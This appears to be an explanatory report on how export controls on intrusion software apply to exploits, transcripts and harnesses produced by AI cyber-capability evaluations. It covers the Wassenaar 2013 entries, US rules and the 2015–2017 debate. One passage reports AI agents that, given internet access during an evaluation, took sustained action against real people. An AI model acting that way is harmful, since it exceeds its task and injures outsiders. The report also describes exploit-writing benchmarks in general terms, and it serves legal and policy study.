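# Export Controls on Intrusion Software and the Cross-Border Sharing of AI-Generated Exploits

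## What export control law covers and what an AI cyber evaluation produces

Export controls are laws that require a government's permission before certain goods, software or knowledge go abroad. They apply to weapons and to dual-use items, which have both civilian and military or security uses and range from valves and lasers to encryption software. Since 2013 an international control list has also covered tools for creating and delivering intrusion software, roughly defined as software that gets past a computer's protections and then takes data or runs an outsider's instructions.

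AI models can now write working exploits, and they do so during safety testing. An exploit is code or input that uses a software flaw to make a system do something its owner did not permit. The government institutes, AI companies and contractors that run these tests are in several countries and want to share the results. Whether they need a licence to do so depends mostly on rules written before these models existed.

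### How a dual-use control works

The international list belongs to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a non-treaty agreement among some 40 states on common lists of arms and dual-use items. Just Security's *Changes to Export Control Arrangement Apply to Computer Exploits and More* explained soon after the 2013 additions that changes to the lists have no legal force until each state writes them into its own law, and that not all states do this in the same way.

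The American version is the best one to learn first, because many of the leading AI laboratories are American and the US text spells out its terms at length. These are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a part of the US Commerce Department, administers. An exporter's duties follow from five facts, which BIS's *Part 732* puts as plain questions. What is the item? Where is it going? Who will receive it? What will they do with it? What else do they do? (The last is about people who finance or ship goods for weapons programmes.)

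A California company that wants to send a program to a partner abroad first looks for it on the Commerce Control List, where each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), such as 4D004. The company may classify the program itself or ask BIS for a ruling, but misclassifying it does not excuse the company from needing a licence. Items that are subject to the regulations but not on the list fall into a catch-all category, EAR99.

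If the program does have an entry, the entry gives one or more reasons for control, such as national security or anti-terrorism. The company then checks the Country Chart, a grid of countries against reasons. If the relevant cell has an X, the company must apply for a licence to export the program unless it meets the conditions of a licence exception, which is a standing permission for a class of exports. According to BIS's *Part 730*, a "relatively small percentage" of exports under the regulations require an application.

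An export that passes all of these tests can still be prohibited because of its recipient or end use. Some prohibitions apply to everything under the EAR, including EAR99 items, which are not on the control list. They cover dealings with people whom BIS has barred from exporting, certain weapons-related and military-intelligence uses, embargoed countries, and proceeding with a transaction while knowing that a violation is about to occur. Licence exceptions generally do not override these prohibitions.

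Under BIS's *Part 734*, the regulations apply to every item in the United States and to US-origin items wherever they are, so a British institute that forwards an American program to Paris is making a "reexport" and has to go through the same questions. Foreign software that contains American code can also be covered, generally once the controlled American part exceeds 10 or 25 per cent of the software's value, depending on the destination. Other countries' laws still apply, so an exporter who complies with US rules may still be breaking UK law, and vice versa.

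### Exports without a shipment

Sending or carrying software or knowledge out of the country by any means is an export. This includes emailing it as an attachment, uploading it to a server abroad, or taking it on a laptop in hand luggage.

BIS defines software as one or more programs "fixed in any tangible medium of expression". Programmers read and write source code, which is translated into object code for the machine to run. Technology is defined more narrowly than in ordinary speech, as the information necessary to develop, produce or use an item (the full definition adds installation, repair and a few other activities). It can take any form, including a drawing, a manual or something said aloud. Information that does not meet this definition is outside the licensing rules, so whether the rules apply can depend on whether the information is "necessary".

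A person releases technology or source code by letting a foreigner inspect an item in a way that reveals it, or by discussing it with them in speech or writing. A release inside the United States is a deemed export, which the law treats as an export to the foreigner's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If an engineer in San Francisco shows controlled source code to a French colleague who is in the country on a work visa, the engineer has exported it to France. Giving that colleague the compiled program in San Francisco would not be a deemed export, because the rule does not cover object code. Emailing the program to Paris would still be an export.

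BIS wrote most of these definitions into their present form in June 2016, in a rule that the Federal Register (2016) printed, partly to bring them closer to the State Department's separate regulations on arms. That rule also put some limits on "release". Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points to BIS's explanation at the time that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that merely being able to get at technology is not one either, since nothing has yet come to light. (Whether a provider exports anything when its AI model answers a prompt from abroad became a live dispute in June 2026.)

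Sending or storing unclassified software or technology abroad does not count as an export if the sender protects it with end-to-end encryption of a specified strength and does not intentionally store it in a country under a US arms embargo. However, anyone who shares a password knowing that the recipient will use it to open a controlled file without the required authorisation needs the same authorisation as for sending the file. A laboratory can therefore store an exploit encrypted this way on a cloud server in Frankfurt without exporting it, but this does not entitle it to let a colleague there read the file.

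### Published information and fundamental research

Two exclusions take a large amount of technical work out of the regulations altogether.

Unclassified technology or software is "published" once it is available to the public and anyone may pass it on without restriction. eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, from the online version of the US regulations as of August 2026, lists public websites, open libraries and conferences that the interested public can attend as examples. Submitting a paper or dataset to a journal or to the organisers of an open conference also qualifies, if the author intends it to become public on acceptance. The section makes exceptions for some encryption software and for files that let a machine tool make a gun, but otherwise contains no test of how harmful the information is.

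The result looks backwards, because a researcher may need a licence to email a dangerous program to a single trusted colleague abroad, but posting it publicly puts it outside the regulations. The Harvard Law Review essay explains the exclusion as an expression of First Amendment values of free access to information. The exclusion also makes practical sense, because a licence requirement achieves very little for a file that anyone can already download.

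The other exclusion covers fundamental research, which is work in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share widely, and for which they have accepted no proprietary or national security restrictions. BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs* derives this exclusion from the rule on publication, on the grounds that if published results are free of control, research intended for publication should be too, even if no journal accepts it. Without this exclusion, every university laboratory with a foreign doctoral student would have to worry about deemed exports.

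But the exclusion applies only if the results are intended for publication. Once a researcher or company decides to keep them restricted or proprietary, they become subject to the EAR. Some reviews before publication don't affect the exclusion, such as one that briefly delays publication to protect a patent, a sponsor's check that the results don't reveal its own secrets, or a US federal agency's process for clearing what its scientists release. The exclusion also covers only the results of the research, not controlled software supplied to carry it out.

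The fundamental-research exclusion fits security research badly, because responsible researchers withhold the details of a flaw until there is a fix. Anthropic used its Claude Mythos Preview model to find thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, but gave technical details only for a subset that had already been patched. The regulation lists the kinds of review that are compatible with the exclusion, and waiting for a patch is not one of them. A laboratory that relied on the exclusion while withholding the remaining flaws would probably have a weak case, at least until it was free to publish.

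### What an AI cyber evaluation leaves behind

A cyber evaluation tests how well an AI model can attack computer systems. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses both narrow tasks, which each test a particular skill, and "cyber ranges", which are simulated networks that the model must work through machine by machine.

ExploitBench, a set of narrow tasks built by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, illustrates the procedure. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic ran it. The model receives a flawed version of V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, along with the patch that fixed the flaw, and has to write an exploit. An automatic checker tests for 16 capabilities, ranging from reaching or triggering the flaw to "arbitrary code execution", which means making V8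 run any instructions the model supplies. In a browser, that is like taking over the whole tab. Mythos Preview reached arbitrary code execution for 21 of the 41 flaws, and no other model in Anthropic's runs did so for any of them.

Ranges test whether a model can sustain a long attack more than they test its skill at individual steps. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps spread over about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the most capable American models completed 28.5 steps on average and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, completed 17. The Last Ones has a deliberately built attack path, but the newest range, Zero Energy, does not. Two OpenAI models have solved Zero Energy, as AISI reported alongside its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6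 Astra* (2026). AISI ran those tests with the models' cyber safeguards switched off, so the results show what the models can do rather than what an ordinary customer would get from them.

An evaluation of this sort can leave seven kinds of material on the evaluator's disks:

- A vulnerability report describes a flaw: where it is, what triggers it and what an attacker might gain from it.
- A crash-only proof of concept is a minimal input that shows the flaw is real by making the program fall over, and does nothing more.
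- A working exploit goes on to take control, for example by running code of the attacker's choosing.
- An exploit chain joins several steps into one attack. Taking over a browser tab still leaves the attacker inside the tab, and a chain adds whatever is necessary to get out of it and into the rest of the machine.
- A transcript is the log of a run, with what the model wrote, the commands it issued and what came back.
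- An agent harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act.
- A test environment is the target itself, such as a deliberately outdated program or a whole simulated company network.

Turning a crash into a working exploit takes much more work, and this is where models have improved most visibly. In ExploitGym, another benchmark that Cheng and colleagues discuss, the model starts with a demonstration that the flaw exists and has to turn it into unauthorised code execution. With two hours per task and the usual defences off, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 of 898 tasks using the intended flaw, compared with 15 for Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model.

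Transcripts are the largest item and the hardest to generalize about. ExploitBench alone produces 246 per model (41 flaws, three trials, two versions of the instructions), each up to 300 turns long. One transcript may contain only failed attempts, while another may contain a complete exploit in several drafts, with the model's reasoning about why each draft failed.

A harness can determine whether an attack succeeds. When Cheng and colleagues published their results in May 2026, only one model on the ExploitBench scoreboard apart from Mythos Preview had reached arbitrary code execution. It had done so for two flaws, and only with a proprietary harness.

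Evaluators have learned that test environments need to be well isolated. In one cyber evaluation, AISI gave agents internet access to match the tools a real attacker would have, and in a small number of runs the agents took sustained action against real people. AISI paused its riskiest tests, and its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the changes the institute made before resuming most of its work that autumn. Anyone who receives an exploit and a harness from abroad needs somewhere safe to run them, which is a reason to share test environments across borders as well.

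### Who exchanges this material

The testing institutes are government bodies. AISI is a directorate of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). AI laboratories such as Anthropic and OpenAI test their own models and also deal with outsiders. Anthropic, for example, gave all its ExploitBench results and transcripts to the benchmark's authors, who verified them. Private evaluators and contractors also run tests. Irregular, a security firm, ran its own tests on Kimi K3 and published them in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*.

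AI cyber evaluation is already international. In the Kimi K3 assessment, a British and an American institute jointly tested a Chinese model on a benchmark from a university in Pittsburgh. The work is also urgent, because a known flaw stays dangerous until users install the fix. Axios reported in June 2026 that Mythos Preview could turn a newly disclosed flaw into a working exploit in hours, a task that used to take weeks (*Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours*).

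A hypothetical package of files from an AI cyber evaluation can show how the law applies. It contains 40 vulnerability reports, 12 crash-only proofs of concept, 5 working exploits, 1 exploit chain, 900 transcripts and 1 agent harness, but no test environment. The number of transcripts is plausible because four models would produce more than 900 on ExploitBench alone.

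## The 2013 Wassenaar controls on intrusion software

The rules that bear most directly on such a package were written with spyware in mind. In December 2013, the states of the Wassenaar Arrangement added to their dual-use list the tools for making and running intrusion software and the know-how for developing it. Most national rules on exploits copy or adapt that text.

### Spyware for governments

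By the early 2010s, several companies were selling police forces and intelligence agencies software that secretly reads other people's computers and phones. Two of the best known were FinFisher, formerly Gamma Group, and HackingTeam. Both said they sold only to governments, but that restriction gave little protection to dissidents living under some of those governments.

Collin Anderson's *Considerations on Wassenaar Arrangement Control List Additions for Surveillance Technologies*, a paper on the website of the digital rights group Access Now, uses leaked documents to describe one sale. In June 2010 Gamma and a partner, Dreamlab Technologies, negotiated to supply a customer in Oman with equipment that is installed at an internet provider and inserts spyware into ordinary downloads. The contract included a year of updates from Gamma and 45 billable days of work by Dreamlab, such as analysing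 the network and training staff on site. In Turkmenistan the same product gave the authorities access to all of the country's international internet traffic.

Ruohonen and Kimppa (2019), in *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again*, trace the 2013 controls to cases like these. They argue that once policymakers thought of such products as cyber weapons, export controls for weapons were the obvious next step. Legislators in both Europe and the United States had called for restrictions. Marietje Schaake, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, welcomed attention to the issue on her blog, and the Dutch post *“Intrusion software” now export-controlled as “dual-use” under Wassenaar Arrangement* (2013) quoted her when the decision came out. The campaign group Privacy International had publicised the British government's admission that it was already controlling exports of a Gamma product. But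 Britain controlled the product because it contained encryption, which had little to do with why anyone objected to the sale.

Britain proposed the intrusion controls, and France proposed a companion control on network surveillance. Officials from both countries explained them in a set of slides, the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Major changes made to the WA-LISTS 2012-2016* (2017). The British official, John King, discussed cyber attacks by criminals and states before turning to companies that build hacking toolkits and to police use of those toolkits. So human rights were a large part of the motive but not all of it. Ruohonen and Kimppa point out that there was little public debate before the controls were agreed, and many security researchers learned of the wording only once it was final.

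### The definition of intrusion software

The definition has two halves, and a program has to meet both.

The first half is about design. Someone must have "specially designed or modified" the program either to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat protective countermeasures. Monitoring tools are products that watch what happens on a device, such as antivirus software and firewalls. Protective countermeasures are techniques for making sure that code runs safely, and the technical notes to the definition give three examples:

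- Data Execution Prevention marks parts of memory as data, so that the processor refuses to run anything an attacker has put there.
- Address Space Layout Randomisation (ASLR) loads a program's parts at unpredictable places in memory, so that an attacker does not know where to aim.
- Sandboxing confines a program, such as a browser tab, so that it can do little harm to the rest of the machine.

A password is a different sort of protection. Anderson accordingly leaves programs that break into accounts by guessing passwords outside the control.

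The second half of the definition covers what the program does. It must either take or change data on the device, or alter "the standard execution path of a program or process" so that instructions from outside can run. This path is the order of steps that a program would normally follow. Many exploits divert it, for instance by overwriting the place in memory that determines where the program goes next.

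Several kinds of legitimate software would meet this description or come close, so the definition excludes them by name. It excludes debuggers and reverse engineering tools, which programmers use to analyze software, hypervisors, which run several virtual computers on one machine, and digital rights management software, which stops people copying films and games. It also excludes software that manufacturers, administrators or users install to track or recover their own equipment. A program that reports the location of a stolen laptop behaves rather like spyware, but it reports to the laptop's owner.

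FinFisher's main product, FinSpy, clearly meets both halves of the definition. Its makers designed it to evade antivirus software, and it copies data from the target's machine.

A proof of concept that only crashes a program is nearly as easy to classify, and it is not intrusion software. Suppose a researcher discovers that a malformed picture makes an image viewer crash, and writes a short script that produces such a picture. The script doesn't hide from antivirus software or get around ASLR, and it doesn't copy or change the user's files. The crash diverts the viewer from its normal execution path, but under the definition a diversion counts only if it lets outside instructions run, and here the viewer just stops.

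Suppose the researcher keeps going, finds a way around ASLR and makes the picture open the calculator, a traditional, harmless way to show that an attacker could have run any code. This working exploit seems to meet both halves of the definition, because it defeats a protective countermeasure and makes the viewer run instructions from outside. The definition contains no test of intent or harm, so a harmless demonstration isn't exempt.

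Not everyone accepts this reading. Bratus, Capelis and colleagues (2014), in *Why Wassenaar Arrangement’s Definitions of Intrusion Software and Controlled Items*, count exploits as intrusion software and object to the definition partly for that reason. Anderson believes the drafters were not targeting exploits and urges governments not to extend the term to include them. But he concedes that a proof of concept may bypass a countermeasure and then run outside instructions, which is more or less what the definition describes. He may well be right about the drafters' aims, but the wording better fits Bratus and colleagues' reading. An exploit for an old device with no such countermeasures is harder to classify, since it may have nothing to bypass.

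### Controls on the tools around it

Having defined intrusion software, the drafters did not put it on the list. They listed three kinds of things connected with it:

- 4.A.5 covers systems, equipment and components specially designed or modified to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software.
- 4.D.4 covers software specially designed or modified for the same purposes.
- 4.E.1.c covers technology for the development of intrusion software.

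(The 4 stands for the "Computers" category, and the letters for equipment, software and technology. The American code 4D004 corresponds to 4.D.4.)

The 2013 controls are easy to misread. Even the Wassenaar Arrangement's official *Summary of Changes* (2013) has "new entry for 'intrusion software'" beside all three items. Just Security initially reported that the changes controlled previously unknown exploits, and the exploit dealer VUPEN also thought the new restrictions applied to its products.

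FinFisher's catalogue makes the structure clearer. FinSpy is the program that ends up on the victim's computer, and none of the three entries covers it. But a government can't do much with FinSpy alone, and Anderson finds that the products around it do fall under the 2013 entries:

| Product | What it does | Connection with FinSpy | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| FinSpy Agent | Lists the targets, displays what FinSpy has collected and helps to create new copies | Generation and operation | 4.D.4 |
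| FinFly Web | Builds fake websites that trick people into installing FinSpy | Delivery | 4.D.4 |
| FinFly ISP | Inserts FinSpy into downloads at an internet provider | Delivery | 4.A.5 |
| FinSpy Relay | Disguises where the stolen data is going | Communication | 4.D.4 |

The word "generation" extends the controls beyond spyware. Bratus and colleagues warned that it would cover tools for automatic exploit generation, then a promising line of academic research. They argued that security researchers need to exchange the programs that find flaws and produce exploits, as well as the exploits themselves.

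Bratus and colleagues, citing Privacy International, say the drafters chose this roundabout structure because controlling malware itself would have made it harder for malware researchers to communicate with one another, and harder to discover new vulnerabilities. Antivirus companies, for example, need to send samples across borders quickly.

King gave more bureaucratic reasons for not controlling intrusion software itself in the Wassenaar Arrangement's slides. Every instance is different, and any infected device might be an export violation. For example, a business traveller whose phone had caught spyware in Paris would be exporting it by flying home to Tokyo. King listed malware samples and bug bounty reports, in which researchers tell a company about flaws in return for a reward, as things the entries do not control. His examples of controlled items were malware toolkits for the police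 and software for penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weak points.

Some of the tools are also exempt under a general rule for software that is in the public domain, or that is sold openly and needs no substantial support from the seller. This rule exempts open-source penetration testing software, and Anderson includes Metasploit, a widely used example. It also exempts BlackShades, a spyware program that anyone could buy for $40. The export controls therefore do not stop someone from buying BlackShades from abroad to spy on a spouse, although Anderson notes that other laws restrict its sale in the United States and elsewhere. FinFisher is not exempt, because it was sold only to governments, at a price of at least €1,170 for each device they targeted.

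### The reach of the technology entry

Entries 4.A.5 and 4.D.4 cover only the tools that support intrusion software, while 4.E.1.c covers knowledge of how to make the software itself. Under these entries, a company could export finished spyware without a licence but still need one to export a document explaining how to write it.

The entry is also broad because the Arrangement defines "development" as all stages before serial production, including design research, design analyses and prototype testing. And while 4.A.5 and 4.D.4 apply only to items specially designed or modified for the purpose, 4.E.1.c places no such condition on information. An email explaining how to get past ASLR in a particular browser and take control of it could be controlled technology if the information is necessary for developing an exploit that counts as intrusion software. This is true whether the sender wants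 to attack the browser or help its maker fix it. Sharing the information by phone might also be controlled, and under the US rule on deemed exports the recipient need not be abroad.

The controls exempt basic scientific research and technology in the public domain, so the same explanation on a public website would not be controlled. A bare report that a browser crashes on a certain page may also contain too little information to count as technology for developing anything.

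Anderson is reassured that 4.E.1.c mentions only development, when most of the Arrangement's technology entries also cover production and use. He concludes that it would not cover training customers or supporting them after a sale, and recommends that governments concentrate on consultancy before installation, such as Dreamlab's work in Oman. He is right about 4.E.1.c but leaves out related entries in the "Computers" category. Bratus and colleagues show that one of these, 4.E.1.a, covers technology to develop, produce or use the equipment and software the category lists. Anderson himself classifies FinSpy Agent under 4.D.4, and teaching a police force to operate it looks a lot like providing technology for its use. A similar general entry covers software for developing or producing the listed tools.

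Researchers complained mainly that the technology entry was too broad, and in 2017 the participating states added exemptions for vulnerability disclosure and cyber incident response.

### The companion entry on network surveillance

In the same month the states added 5.A.1.j, which covers systems for monitoring internet traffic in bulk. It has little bearing on exploits, but it shows that the drafters could write much narrower controls when they chose to.

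Entry 5.A.1.j covers a system only if it analyses traffic at the application layer (the level of emails and web pages), extracts content and metadata from it, and indexes the results, all on a carrier-class network such as a country's internet backbone. The system must also be specially designed both to search by personal details, such as a family name or street address, and to map the relationships of a person or group. Because a product must meet all these criteria, Anderson expects the entry to exclude most deep packet inspection equipment, which examines the contents of internet traffic. Providers use this equipment to manage their networks, and some governments use it for censorship.

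The intrusion software definition describes a kind of behaviour, and plenty of ordinary software behaves in similar ways. The definition has no comparable list of features that a product must combine. It also lacks the numerical thresholds common elsewhere in the "Computers" category, where an entry may depend on how many calculations a machine performs per second.

### Membership and legal force

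The list doesn't bind exporters until a state legislates, and states have more freedom than they did under the Arrangement's predecessor, COCOM, a Cold War body of seventeen countries that restricted exports to the Soviet bloc and China and dissolved in 1994. COCOM members could review one another's exports in advance, but Ruohonen and Kimppa explain that Wassenaar states cannot. A company that can't get permission in one country may be able to supply the same customer through a subsidiary in another.

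The states change the list by consensus at an annual plenary meeting, normally in Vienna. They are then responsible for implementing the changes "as soon as possible" (Federal Register, 2017). This can take years, and the United States did not issue its rule on intrusion software until 2021. Some companies acted before their governments did. Just Security reported that VUPEN, a known supplier of exploits to the US National Security Agency, responded to the 2013 decision by limiting its sales to approved government agencies in approved countries.

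The Wassenaar Arrangement had 41 participating states in 2013, and India joined in 2017. The *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) names all 42, including the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea and every EU country except Cyprus. Russia and Ukraine are both members, so in principle either can block a change to the control list. China and Israel have never joined, although both have large cyber industries.

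### The wording in 2026

Two of the three entries have changed since the commentary of 2014 and 2015 was written. The 2016 plenary amended the opening words of 4.A.5 and 4.D.4, substituting "command and control" for "operation" and "communication with", as the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Summary of Changes to 2016 Lists* (2017) records. An item now falls under these two entries if someone specially designed or modified it to generate intrusion software, to deliver it, or to exercise command and control over it.

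Replacing "communication with" with "command and control" narrowed the controls somewhat. "Communication with" could describe almost any program made to exchange data with spyware, perhaps including one that a defender had written to study it. "Command and control" is the security industry's term for how an attacker directs machines that are already infected. FinSpy Agent would still be covered, but it is less certain that a program that only relays stolen data would be.

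The 2017 plenary did not change these words but added notes to 4.D.4 and 4.E.1 (Wassenaar Arrangement, *Summary of Changes to 2017 Lists*, 2017). These notes contain the exemptions for vulnerability disclosure and cyber incident response. Neither plenary changed the definition of intrusion software.

Later plenaries seem not to have revisited the intrusion software controls. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Summary of Changes to 2018 Lists* (2018) shows no amendments to the "Computers" category, and its *Summary of Changes* (2021) shows only one, to an unrelated entry on computer performance (4.A.3.b). The chair's statement on the December 2025 plenary mentions lasers, cameras, parachutes and several other items, but nothing related to intrusion software. In September 2026, the EU updated its own list to match the 2025 decisions, and The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech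 goods with military potential* (2026) highlighted additions in areas such as chipmaking and advanced computing.

The chair's statement and the newspaper report describe only some of the changes, so they don't rule out a small amendment. The 2013 text as amended in 2016 and 2017 is very probably still current, but an exporter whose decision depends on it should check it against the list that the Arrangement published on 5 December 2025.

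A major rewrite would have been difficult in any case. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, found that the war in Ukraine was still affecting the export control groups' work in 2025, although they managed to make small updates to their lists. The next Wassenaar plenary is due in Vienna in December 2026.

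## The 2015 US proposal, the researchers' objections and the 2017 amendments

The United States agreed to the intrusion software controls in 2013 but had to write them into its own regulations. BIS published a draft rule on 20 May 2015 and gave the public two months to comment. Researchers and security companies objected so strongly that the government dropped the draft and asked the other Wassenaar states to change the international text instead. In December 2017 they agreed to exempt know-how that people exchange to fix a flaw or deal with an attack.

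### The proposed rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015) used the international definition of intrusion software and gave the three 2013 entries US control numbers: 4A005 for equipment, 4D004 for software and 4E001.c for technology. Each participating country sets its own licensing policy for listed items, and the Bureau proposed a strict one.

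The 2015 proposal would have required a licence to export cybersecurity items to any country except Canada, with almost no exceptions. American companies can normally use one licence exception to send many dual-use items to close allies and another to export mass-market software. BIS proposed to make both unavailable for cybersecurity items, along with the exception for encryption products, which then covered many security tools. Only part of the exception for governments would have remained, covering exports by, to or on behalf of the US government.

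BIS promised to look favourably on applications to supply US companies and their subsidiaries outside certain countries of concern, commercial partners in closely allied countries, and the governments of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. A "foreign commercial partner" had to have a contract with the US company and a business need for its proprietary information, so an informal research collaborator would not have qualified. BIS would decide other applications case by case, taking human rights into account.

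However, BIS would by default refuse a licence for any item that had or supported "rootkit or zero-day exploit capabilities". A rootkit is software that hides deep inside an operating system so that whoever planted it can keep control of the machine. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. The proposal defined neither term. Applicants would have to explain in a letter how they had kept these functions out of their product, or declare them, and BIS could ask for the relevant source code.

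BIS alarmed researchers most by writing in the preamble that controlled technology included "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers". Proprietary research is research that its owner keeps private, which includes much of security companies' work and nearly all work on flaws that have no fix yet.

BIS admitted that it did not know what effect the rule would have, so it asked for comments, even though rules on foreign affairs are exempt from the usual requirement to consult. One of its questions was whether the rule would harm "legitimate vulnerability research, audits, testing or screening".

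### How BIS understood the controls

In response to the first complaints, BIS published answers to 32 frequently asked questions, according to *Cyber-Surveillance Export Control Reform in the United States* (Lichtenbaum, Addis and Hindin, 2019). Bratus (2015), a Dartmouth College computer scientist who had co-written the 2014 critique of the Wassenaar text, quoted many of these answers in his comment to BIS and replied to them one by one.

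BIS accepted that exploits could be intrusion software, but pointed out that the new entries did not control intrusion software. A researcher could therefore send an exploit or a proof of concept abroad without a licence, even if it used a zero-day flaw. The licence requirement would apply to the tools for generating and delivering exploits, and to some of the knowledge needed to develop them.

The agency then tried to specify which knowledge it would control. Researchers could explain without a licence how to look for a flaw, what caused it and how to test it, for instance by feeding a program unusual inputs. They would need a licence to export technical data for creating an exploit that could "reliably and predictably defeat protective countermeasures" and extract information, or instructions for building an exploit into a delivery platform.

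A researcher whose malformed picture crashes an image viewer could tell a foreign colleague that the viewer copies too much data into a small area of memory, but she might need a licence to explain how to arrange that data so that the viewer runs it despite ASLR.

Bratus thought this line was impossible to draw, because a detailed account of an unknown flaw gives somebody the ability to exploit it. He compared it to the formula for quadratic equations, because anyone who understands the formula can solve the equations. This goes too far, because the AI models in the ExploitGym tests mostly failed to exploit flaws that they had been shown. Knowing how to exploit a flaw therefore often takes more than knowing about the flaw.

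But Bratus replied more convincingly that software makers have limited time and prioritize flaws that attackers can still exploit despite modern protections. The BIS proposal would therefore have controlled the information makers most needed and left less useful information uncontrolled.

He also pointed out a contradiction in BIS's position on harmless demonstrations. The agency believed that software that only leaves evidence of a successful break-in would fall outside the definition of intrusion software. But an exploit that opens the calculator only leaves such evidence, and it still meets the definition.

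### Objections to the international text

Many of the complaints were about wording that BIS had copied, so they applied equally to other countries that adopted it.

Bratus and colleagues had argued in 2014 that changing a program's "standard execution path" is an ordinary engineering technique. Microsoft's Detours library intercepts and changes what other programs do, and developers use it for monitoring, debugging and security patches. BlackICE, an early personal firewall for Windows, installed itself by altering the operating system in a similar way. Hinck (2018) reports in *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* that the security companies Symantec and FireEye made the same argument about products that "hook" into a system to protect it.

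These examples don't quite prove the point, because intrusion software must also evade monitoring tools or defeat protective countermeasures. Anderson therefore puts BlackICE outside the definition. Bratus's 2015 comment gives harder cases. Software in power stations can stay in use for twenty years or more, sometimes long after its maker has stopped supporting it. An outside engineer patching it may have to bypass its integrity checks and then change how it runs, which appears to meet both halves of the definition. Bratus also cites a Cisco tool that exploited a flaw in the TeslaCrypt ransomware to extract the decryption key so victims could recover their files.

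Bratus and colleagues wanted the controls to cover "exfiltration software" instead of intrusion software. They meant, roughly, software that sends out data it did not create, without informed permission from the data's creator or the computer's user. FinSpy would clearly qualify, but an exploit that only opens the calculator would not. The proposal suited the human rights case for the controls well, but it would have left out software built to sabotage a machine without stealing anything. Britain had cited cyber attacks by criminals and states as part of its case for the controls. The Wassenaar states kept their definition of intrusion software.

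The phrase "communication with" intrusion software caused a different problem. Antivirus companies study malware by running it safely in isolated environments called sandboxes, which have to communicate with it. Training courses and hacking competitions also need software that deals with exploits, including programs with deliberate flaws for students to attack. BIS had told the public that, apart from penetration testing products, it knew of no defensive products that the rule would catch. Bratus had found several others, which the rule would catch because of the 2013 text rather than BIS's reading of it.

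### Telling a foreign company about a flaw

Commenters described to BIS a case in which an American researcher discovers a flaw in a foreign company's software and has to apply for a licence before warning the company. BIS answered that the researcher could report the flaw and send the exploit without a licence, but might need one for any accompanying information on how to develop the exploit, unless she intended to publish that information.

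So the company could receive a working attack on its own product without an explanation of how it worked, and its engineers would have to figure that out themselves. Bratus warned that if they failed, they might release a patch that stopped that exploit but left the underlying weakness in place. He noted that companies had often rated a flaw as minor and then raised the rating, sometimes to critical, after researchers sent more details.

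Publishing the explanation would have taken it outside the regulations, but publication is sometimes the worst option. Owners of industrial control systems may be unable to install a fix quickly, or at all, and many reports about such systems never become public. Bratus's group had to sign a non-disclosure agreement to get access to electricity grid equipment and study its security.

He also supervised foreign graduate students, so under the deemed export rule a discussion in his New Hampshire laboratory could have required a licence. Speakers at hacking conferences faced a similar risk. Their public talks were exempt, but many also taught paid private courses, which lasted several days and covered the same subject in much more detail.

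This objection was well founded, mainly because entry 4.E.1.c had no exemption in 2015 for people trying to get a flaw fixed. BIS could have softened the effect with a licence exception for security research but did not offer one. Its reference to "proprietary research" added to the problem by suggesting a broad reading of the entry.

Some commenters also feared, less convincingly, that the victim of a rootkit would need a licence to share an infected device with a foreign forensic specialist. BIS said the proposal would not restrict the export of malware samples, so the infection alone should not have made the device a controlled item.

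### Objections to what BIS had added

The presumption of refusal was not in the Wassenaar text. Bratus objected that "zero-day" describes what people know about a flaw, which cannot be determined by examining the software. A flaw may be new to the target of an attack but familiar to antivirus companies, or known in only one part of the security community. "Rootkit" was also a poor legal category, because Kaspersky's antivirus products and Sony's music copy-protection software had both used rootkit techniques.

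BIS replied that a product already covered by the new entries was "presumed to be offensive by design" if it incorporated a rootkit or a zero-day exploit. Oddly, this meant that a company could send a zero-day exploit abroad without a licence, but should expect BIS to refuse a licence for a penetration testing product that contained the same exploit.

Multinational companies objected most to the lack of exceptions. Iván Arce, a co-founder of Core Security Technologies, gave Bratus the example of an American company with a foreign subsidiary. The head office has bought Canvas, a commercial penetration testing tool, and an administrator at the subsidiary wants to use it to check 3,000 devices for a newly disclosed flaw. The head office must first get a licence to send her the tool. Arce expected this to take from days to several weeks, and attackers could exploit the flaw in the meantime. BIS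 confirmed that there was no exception for transfers within a company. It promised to treat subsidiaries favourably, but this would not have helped much because companies would still have had to wait for a licence.

BIS was responsible for these problems because it could have adopted the Wassenaar entries and avoided the problems, either by keeping the existing exceptions or by writing a new one for defensive work.

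### The fear of fragmentation

Independent researchers had a more political objection, directed at the Wassenaar controls as a whole. Informal groups spread over several countries do much of the work in security research, and they share code and carry working exploits across borders. The objectors feared that if export law made this risky, researchers would work only with people in their own countries or move to defence contractors, which have lawyers and are used to separating staff by nationality. The public would then learn less about flaws in the software it uses.

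They also worried about the power a licence requirement gives a government. An official who can refuse a licence can ask for something in return for granting it, such as a few months to use a flaw before the software's maker learns of it. A researcher might also need an export licence to report a flaw to a foreign company, but doesn't need one to sell an exploit to his own country's intelligence service. The controls could therefore encourage the exploit trade that some of their supporters wanted to restrict.

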